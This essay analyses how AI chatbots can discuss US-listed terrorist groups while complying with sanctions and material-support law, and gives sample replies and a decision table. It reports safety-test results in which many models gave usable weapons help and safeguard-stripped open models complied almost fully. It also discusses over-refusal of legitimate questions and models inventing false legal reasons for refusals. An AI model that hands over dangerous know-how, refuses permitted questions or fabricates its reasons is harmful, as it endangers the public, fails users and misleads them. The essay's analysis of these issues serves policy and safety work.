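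Account screening has more to offer, but only if it goes beyond comparing names with the SDN List. The list names leaders and financiers but not every fighter, and a fighter can give a false name. OpenAI recognised the suspected North Korean hackers from their behaviour, which overlapped with what the security firm Trellix had reported. Behavioural screening can also find dangerous people who belong to no group, but closing an account does not stop the person from causing harm. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the shooting but had not alerted the police.

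A ban on naming terrorist groups is the hardest of these limits to defend. It would stop a schoolteacher in Maiduguri from asking which districts Boko Haram has attacked, but it wouldn't stop a fighter from asking for help with a broken weapon, because he can do that without naming the group.

Refusing dangerous help to everyone is the only one of the four limits that fits every row of the table, because it doesn't depend on knowing who the user is. But it works only if the model refuses, and many models don't. In Tech Against Terrorism's July test, the models fully refused 57 percent of requests, and about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, edged weapons and acquiring firearms. Two open models whose safety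 training other people had removed complied with nearly every request.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported in October that three in five of more than 130 models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The standard is strict because a model could fail on one answer out of hundreds, but one such answer may be all an attacker needs. The test used single questions in English with no follow-up, so Tech Against Terrorism regards the results as a minimum.

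These results are a serious problem for anyone relying on refusals alone. They add little support for lists, because the weakness was in how models handled dangerous requests. If a developer added every FTO to a filter, its model would still explain too much about chemical weapons to a user who mentioned no group.

Developers could do more to address terrorist misuse directly. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, found that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a distinct risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists in connection with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Heath, who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, wants terrorism specialists to try regularly to misuse the models. He also found no public case of a government imposing export controls on an AI model because of terrorist use; the June 2026 order to Anthropic had other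 grounds.

### Do lists add protection?

The best argument for list-based limits is that much of what a terrorist group needs looks harmless in a single request. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) examines how AI translation could help the Islamic State spread its propaganda. In a briefing on terrorist finance, Blazakis argues that language models could let groups quickly produce large numbers of personalised fundraising appeals adapted to each audience's culture.

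A rule against harmful answers does not prevent a company from doing useful work for a terrorist group when the group's requests look harmless. The Islamic State's media office might ask a chatbot to translate an Arabic statement about a battle into French, and a war reporter might send exactly the same request. The group's fundraisers might ask for a moving appeal for widows and orphans in a refugee camp, which any charity could need. A model that looks only for dangerous content should help with both. The suspected North Korean job applicants pose the same problem, because a well-written CV is not dangerous.

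This is a good reason to refuse certain customers but a much weaker reason to restrict subjects. If the model refused to translate any text mentioning the Islamic State, it would fail the reporter, a court interpreter and a moderator deciding whether to remove the text. The media office could use one of many other translation programs.

A company can still use a group's name as a reason to look more closely at an account. One translated statement proves very little. If an account translates every statement the Islamic State issues, within minutes of its release, and asks for short versions to post under a dozen names, an employee should probably read the conversations. The account may belong to a news agency, or the employee may find good reason to close it. Either way, the model doesn't have to refuse the next person who asks for a translation.

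The same pattern of use would be just as worrying from a violent neo-Nazi network that no government has listed, so a company shouldn't look only for listed names. A list adds a clear legal reason to cut someone off completely, even from harmless help such as recipes. Without one, each company would have to decide for itself which political movements to refuse ordinary services such as translation. Governments make bad listings too, but they have to announce them, and the people affected can challenge them in court.

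How much a group loses when one company closes its account depends on what else it can use. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people OpenAI catches may use different AI models at different stages of their work, and Boko Haram's members used at least three chatbots. For translation, the next-best model is probably almost as good, so the group still saves nearly as much money. The group loses more on long, complicated work that only the leading models can do well, so a ban could make a real difference there while those models stay ahead.

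## How can a model inform people and still obey these laws?

An AI company can let its model discuss any listed group with almost anyone and still obey US law. The company has to keep out users whom the law bars, and its model has to refuse to work for the groups themselves or to give help that would be dangerous no matter who received it. Most questions about Hezbollah or a Mexican cartel raise none of these problems, but the law is unclear about a few ordinary requests.

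### Three positions

A company could refuse almost anything that mentions a listed name. No AI company openly defends this approach, so one has to infer it from practices such as Meta's former ban on praising anyone on the American lists. There is a reasonable case for it, because a rule based on names is cheap and easy to audit, and the company never has to explain to a prosecutor why its model wrote something helpful about Hamas. But nearly all the burden falls on users, and a fighter can get around the rule by leaving out the group's name.

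Another company might answer everything the law allows. YouTube came close to this in 2008, when it told Senator Lieberman that it defended unpopular views. Among AI companies, xAI came closest with its 2025 policy, which mostly required users to obey the law. An advantage of this approach is that elected legislators set the limits instead of a company's policy staff. But an American acting alone may lawfully praise a massacre, and a model could write him a hundred such posts in different voices. Nobody knows exactly what the law allows a chatbot to do, which makes the approach harder to apply.

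The third position is to judge the user's status and the task separately. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidance for their models is consistent with this approach, since both allow factual discussion of violent groups, but neither company has presented it as a complete answer to these laws. YouTube judges status under a policy, quoted by Douek, of closing any channel that it reasonably believes a member of a foreign terrorist organization (FTO) owns. Judging status and task separately requires more judgement than checking a list of names, and users can lie about who they are. It is still the best of the three positions because sanctions and the material support statute depend mainly on who receives the help.

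### A decision procedure

A company could put the third position into practice with four questions.

1. User: does the law, or the company's own country list, bar this person from the service? The account system should settle this before the conversation starts. The model should not guess from someone's name, language or opinions, but it should flag a plain statement such as "I am a member of the PKK" for staff to review.
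2. Task: does the user want information about a group, or work that the group would receive? Summarising a group's history is information. Drafting its press release is work.
3. Harm: would the help be dangerous whoever asked for it?
4. Place: does a law where the user lives change the answer? The change is usually small, such as leaving out a link to RT for a reader in Spain.

The model should refuse only the part of a request that causes a legal problem. It should handle controlled technical know-how separately, because export rules can depend on both the content of an answer and the user's nationality.

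| Request | User | Task | Harm | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks about Hezbollah's social services | Allowed | Information | No | No change | Answer |
| An aid worker in Afghanistan asks what her charity may pay for | Allowed, if the company serves Afghanistan | Work for a charity | No | No change | Answer, with the licence's conditions |
| A Mexican shopkeeper asks about extortion by a listed cartel | Allowed | Help for a victim | No | Mexican reporting channels | Answer |
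| A patient in Iran asks about insulin | Unclear | No group involved | No | No change | Answer, if the company admits her |
| A self-declared rebel wants a ceasefire proposal | Barred, if he is telling the truth | Work for the group | No | No change | Decline and review the account |
| Someone wants an Islamic State recruitment post | Makes no difference | Promotion of the group | Yes | A crime in many countries | Refuse |

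### The student and Hezbollah

The student's question is the easiest. A good reply would be:

> Hezbollah runs hospitals, clinics, schools and a construction organisation, Jihad al-Bina, mainly in Shia areas of Lebanon where the state has provided little. Supporters see these services as a duty that the government neglected. Critics say the group uses them to win loyalty and recruit. Hezbollah also has seats in parliament and an armed force, which several governments blame for attacks on civilians abroad. The United States has listed the whole group as a Foreign Terrorist Organization since 1997, while the EU has listed only its military wing, since 2013.

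If she then asked how to donate to one of the clinics, the model should warn her that giving money to Hezbollah can be a serious crime, even if she means it for patients.

### The aid worker and the Taliban

Suppose a charity manager in Kandahar asks whether her organization may buy a building permit from a Taliban-run office and pay nurses at a public clinic. The Taliban are blocked persons, but OFAC has already answered most of her question.

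On December 21, 2022, OFAC added or revised humanitarian licences across its sanctions programmes to carry out a UN Security Council resolution. OFAC's *Supplemental Guidance for the Provision of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023) explains that charities may rely on these licences without asking OFAC first. The licences cover work that directly benefits civilians, including relief, education and peacebuilding. A charity may not knowingly send money to a blocked person, except for taxes, fees, permits and utility bills its work requires. OFAC also recognises that some aid may reach a listed group by accident, and says it does not focus enforcement on such cases.

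The Houthis and the Taliban are both blocked under OFAC's terrorism regulations. In its 2024 guidance on Yemen, OFAC confirmed that the licence in those regulations lets charities pay teachers and health workers in areas the Houthis control, provided that the workers are not themselves blocked. The model could therefore reply:

> Your charity can generally pay for the permit if its aid work requires one, and it can generally pay the nurses directly as long as none of them is personally under sanctions. It must not send the Taliban money for other purposes. I suggest keeping receipts and checking OFAC's website before you pay, because licences change. I also suggest speaking to a lawyer first if the office has links to the Haqqani Network, which the United States lists as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, or if your grant has its own conditions.

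The lawyer matters because an OFAC licence does not clearly protect anyone from a material support charge. That risk falls mostly on the charity. The AI company sends no money to anyone, and the charity it is advising is not blocked. OFAC also addressed its 2023 guidance partly to "other service providers" that support aid work. The company would therefore gain very little legal protection by refusing to help her. A more likely obstacle is that she can't open an account, since Anthropic and Google left Afghanistan off their lists of supported countries in the first half of 2026.

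### The shopkeeper and the cartel

A grocer in Guanajuato tells a model that men from the Jalisco cartel want 2,000 pesos a week, and he asks what to do. He is the cartel's victim, and advice on protecting himself is not a service to it. A crude filter might still flag his question just because it involves a payment to a designated foreign terrorist organization.

> Your safety comes first, so it's best not to confront these men or tell them you plan to report them. It would help to write down the dates, the amounts and any phone numbers, and to keep the notes away from the shop. You can report extortion anonymously on 089, or call 911 if you are in immediate danger. If you don't trust the local police, a lawyer or business association may know a safer way to reach state or federal investigators. The United States lists this cartel as a terrorist organisation, so it would be wise to get legal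 advice about any payments if you have US residence or might apply for a visa or asylum there.

The material support statute has no exception for victims of extortion, although a defendant may be able to argue duress. In 2007 the banana company Chiquita pleaded guilty in an American court over payments to Colombian paramilitaries, which it said it had made to protect its workers. A prosecutor would have little reason to pursue a grocer who pays out of fear and has no ties to the United States, but immigration officials might still hold the payments against him. The model should not tell him that it is safe to pay or to refuse.

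### The patient in Iran

A woman in Shiraz, Iran, can't find her usual brand of insulin and asks an AI model whether she can use another. No listed group is involved, so the only legal question is whether an American company may serve her.

> You need to keep taking insulin. Another brand of the same type can often replace yours, but your dose may need to change, so you should speak to a doctor or pharmacist before you switch and check your blood sugar more often afterwards. If you send me the names and strengths on both packages, I can explain how they differ. You need to go to hospital at once if you have high blood sugar and are vomiting, breathing deeply and fast, or unusually drowsy.

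A company's lawyer has to judge whether the Iran internet licence covers a chatbot, and that judgement has become riskier. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists eight general licences suspended indefinitely on August 24 and September 8, including ones for academic exchanges, conferences and personal remittances. The internet licence is not among them. But while OFAC was still encouraging people in May 2024 to apply for specific licences for internet freedom work that the general licence did not cover, it announced on September 10, 2026, that it would deny Iran applications by default, with exceptions such as a risk to life or limb (*Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast*, 2026). A company might still get written permission for a medical chatbot, but probably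 not for one that helps with homework.

American exporters can sell medicine to the patient more easily than AI companies can explain it to her. Between July and September 2025, OFAC received 29 applications to export food, medicine or medical devices to Iran under a trade law passed in 2000. It issued ten licences, denied no applications and returned ten without acting on them.

If she got around a location block, the company may have to close her account, but it should still let the model finish answering an urgent medical question.

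### The rebel who wants peace talks

Suppose a user says he belongs to the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group on the FTO list, and asks the model to draft a ceasefire proposal for its negotiators. The draft would be expert advice to the group, and the Supreme Court held in *Humanitarian Law Project* that Congress may forbid such advice even when its purpose is peaceful. The model could write the same proposal for a student's class exercise.

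> I can't help draft this. The United States lists the ELN as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, and giving it expert advice can be a crime under US law, even when the aim is peace. The governments and organisations that mediate talks work under different rules and may be able to help.

The company's staff should then review the account. A lawyer would have to advise on whether the company "knows" what only its model has read, and whether the model could still explain in general terms how ceasefires work, since both points are unsettled. Once staff confirm that he is a member, the cautious choice is to stop serving him.

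This refusal could do harm, because a better proposal might save lives. But the model refuses here because of the law, and only Congress, the courts or the State Department can change that.

### The recruitment post

The last user wants a post that will persuade young men in Marseille to join the Islamic State, which the model can refuse to write without identifying him.

> I won't write recruitment material for the Islamic State. If you want to understand how it recruits, I can explain its methods and why they appeal to some people. If you are worried about someone, I can help you plan how to talk to them and find a local service that deals with radicalization.

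The model should give much the same answer if he asks for a post for a violent neo-Nazi group that no government has listed. A content moderator might have good reason to want sample posts to test a filter, and the company can arrange that through a business account after checking who she is.

### What to call these groups

When a model mentions that a group is on a terrorist list, it should name the government, the list and the date. "The United States has listed the Taliban as Specially Designated Global Terrorists since 2002" is more useful than "the Taliban are terrorists", because a reader can check it and see whose judgement it is.

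Broadcasters have dealt with the same problem for decades. The BBC tells its journalists not to call anyone a terrorist in their own voice, though they may quote others who do. Tobitt (2023), in *BBC defends decision not to use word 'terrorist' in Hamas reporting*, quotes its guidance that the word "can be a barrier rather than an aid to understanding". The BBC asks them to describe what happened and use specific words such as "bomber", "gunman" or "kidnapper". John Simpson, a veteran BBC correspondent, argued that calling someone a terrorist means taking sides.

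Critics attacked this policy after Hamas killed more than 1,000 people in Israel in October 2023. Grant Shapps, then Britain's defence secretary, objected to the BBC's use of "gunmen" and "militants" and said the broadcaster was treating the two sides as equivalent. BBC Watch's *The BBC and definition of terrorism* (2019) had already disputed the claim that "terrorism" has no agreed definition, because British law defines it and Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, uses that definition.

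BBC Watch is right that terrorism has a legal definition, but the British one can include serious damage to property, which is partly why the government could ban Palestine Action. A broadcaster that adopted it might have to use the word "terrorists" for people who damaged two aircraft, while the Supreme Court was still considering the ban. Shapps had a better point about vague words, because "militant" can describe someone who has never hurt anybody. The BBC's own advice to be specific largely solves that problem, since "gunmen who shot people at a music festival" is clearer than either "militants" or "terrorists".

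The BBC applies its rule strictly. In September 2025, its complaints unit ruled that a presenter had broken the guidelines by calling Hamas a "terror group" on air, according to JNS's *'BBC' censures presenter for calling Hamas a 'terror group'*.

A strict rule against calling attacks terrorism can go badly wrong, as it did for Canada's public broadcaster, the CBC. A memo leaked in August 2026 showed that the CBC had reminded staff not to call the September 11 attacks terrorist attacks in their own words. Associated Press' *After criticism, Canada's CBC changes policy that said not to label 9/11* (2026) reports that American officials and Canadian politicians were furious. The CBC made an exception for September 11, saying the rule had become "an impediment to clarity and public understanding", but it still requires attribution for other events, according to The Jerusalem Post.

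A model should therefore attribute the word "terrorist" where governments or informed people seriously disagree, and use it plainly where they don't. Saying that "some governments consider" September 11 a terrorist attack would suggest a doubt that hardly anyone has. Deciding which cases are settled is difficult. The CBC made its exception a day after the FBI's director, Kash Patel, threatened to end his agency's friendship with Canadian agencies that did not reject the policy. An AI company would do better to write down its test in advance than to make exceptions in response to the loudest complaints.

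Users also ask chatbots a question that newsreaders can usually avoid: "Is Hamas a terrorist organisation?" A chatbot could answer that the United States, Britain and the EU all list Hamas as one. It could add that Hamas fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, most of them civilians, and that some governments, including Turkey's, regard Hamas as a resistance movement.

A model shouldn't automatically condemn a group it is asked about. A student who asks about Hezbollah's clinics doesn't need an opening paragraph condemning Hezbollah, and she may trust the rest of the answer less if she gets one. The model should also avoid the group's own flattering terms, such as "martyrdom operation" for a suicide bombing. Labels for a group can also be wrongly applied to a whole people. Douek notes that in 2023 Instagram's translation software turned the word "Palestinian" in some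 users' profiles into "Palestinian terrorists".

### What governments could clarify

Neither OFAC nor the Justice Department appears to have formally proposed rules for chatbots under these laws. The closest formal proposal came from BSR, which asked Meta to publish its interpretation of the material support law, but Meta refused.

OFAC could publish guidance on whether its internet licences cover AI chat. This would take little effort, and OFAC often issues guidance of this kind. When it moved the Iran internet licence into its permanent regulations in 2024, it published one new and 26 revised answers to common questions, according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Amends the Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*. OFAC's Yemen guidance is a good example to follow because it answers practical questions, mostly with a plain yes or no. For AI, OFAC could say whether an American company may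 answer an Iranian's medical question, and whether it may charge her.

While OFAC is suspending Iran licences, a company that believes it is already covered may prefer not to ask, because OFAC might say no.

A general licence would give companies firmer protection than guidance. It could authorise chatbot answers for people in sanctioned countries while excluding governments, other blocked persons and controlled technology. But Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* warns that OFAC can narrow or withdraw such licences with little notice, so a company might launch a service in Iran and have to withdraw it within weeks. A licence also doesn't oblige anyone to offer a service. Syria had one from May 2025, but Gemini only became available there more than fifteen months later.

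The Justice Department could state that a company does not commit material support merely by offering a general-purpose service to the public, and that it will not prosecute a company that promptly closes an account after learning that an FTO controls it. This policy would remove much of companies' reason to have their models refuse whole subjects, but it would not stop victims from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Some companies might also take it as permission to look less carefully for terrorist users, so the department should exclude companies that deliberately avoid finding them.

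Douek argues that officials may not want to clarify the law. A lawsuit may therefore work better than a request. OFAC dropped its theory about conference speakers only after the Foundation for Global Political Exchange sued.

### What companies could do themselves

Companies could tell users whether a model refused because of the law, a company rule or the danger of the task. If YouTube had told Al-Haq that it closed the group's channel because of sanctions, Al-Haq would have known whom to challenge. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post, but it is not clear that this covers a chatbot's refusal.

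Giving an accurate reason for a refusal can be difficult. A filter can record which rule it applied, but a model that refuses because of its training may not be able to report the cause and may invent a plausible legal reason. The company should therefore let the model cite a law only where its lawyers have confirmed that the law applies. Detailed reasons could also help a determined user rephrase a dangerous request, so the model should give less detail when refusing to explain how to make a bomb than when refusing to discuss an election.

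Appeals matter most when a company closes an account, because the user loses all access at once. A user who only shares a name with a blocked person should be able to send proof of identity to a human reviewer. If the user is the blocked person, the company can't restore the account without a licence or an exemption, and the user has to ask OFAC to be removed from the sanctions list.

Reviewing individual refusals would be expensive. Suppose a chatbot receives 500 million messages a day and refuses one in a thousand. If users appealed 1 percent of those refusals, the company would get 5,000 appeals a day. At ten minutes each, it would need about 100 people working eight-hour days. It would be cheaper for the company to let users report bad refusals with one click, then review a sample of the reports and correct recurring mistakes.

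Quick updates are the easiest of these remedies, and companies can make them without permission. On August 24, 2026, the State Department ended the terrorist listing of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham. The same day, OFAC took the group off the SDN List and revoked the Syria licence that the listing had made necessary, according to Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026). Without an update, a model trained that spring would then have been wrong about all three.

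A company can prevent most such errors by having the model check the current official lists whenever a user asks about a group's status. This makes each answer slightly slower, and the model could still misread an alias or confuse two groups with similar names. If the model can't access the lists, it should give the date of its information. For example, "The United States listed this group as of March 2026" remains true after the listing ends, and the reader knows what to check.
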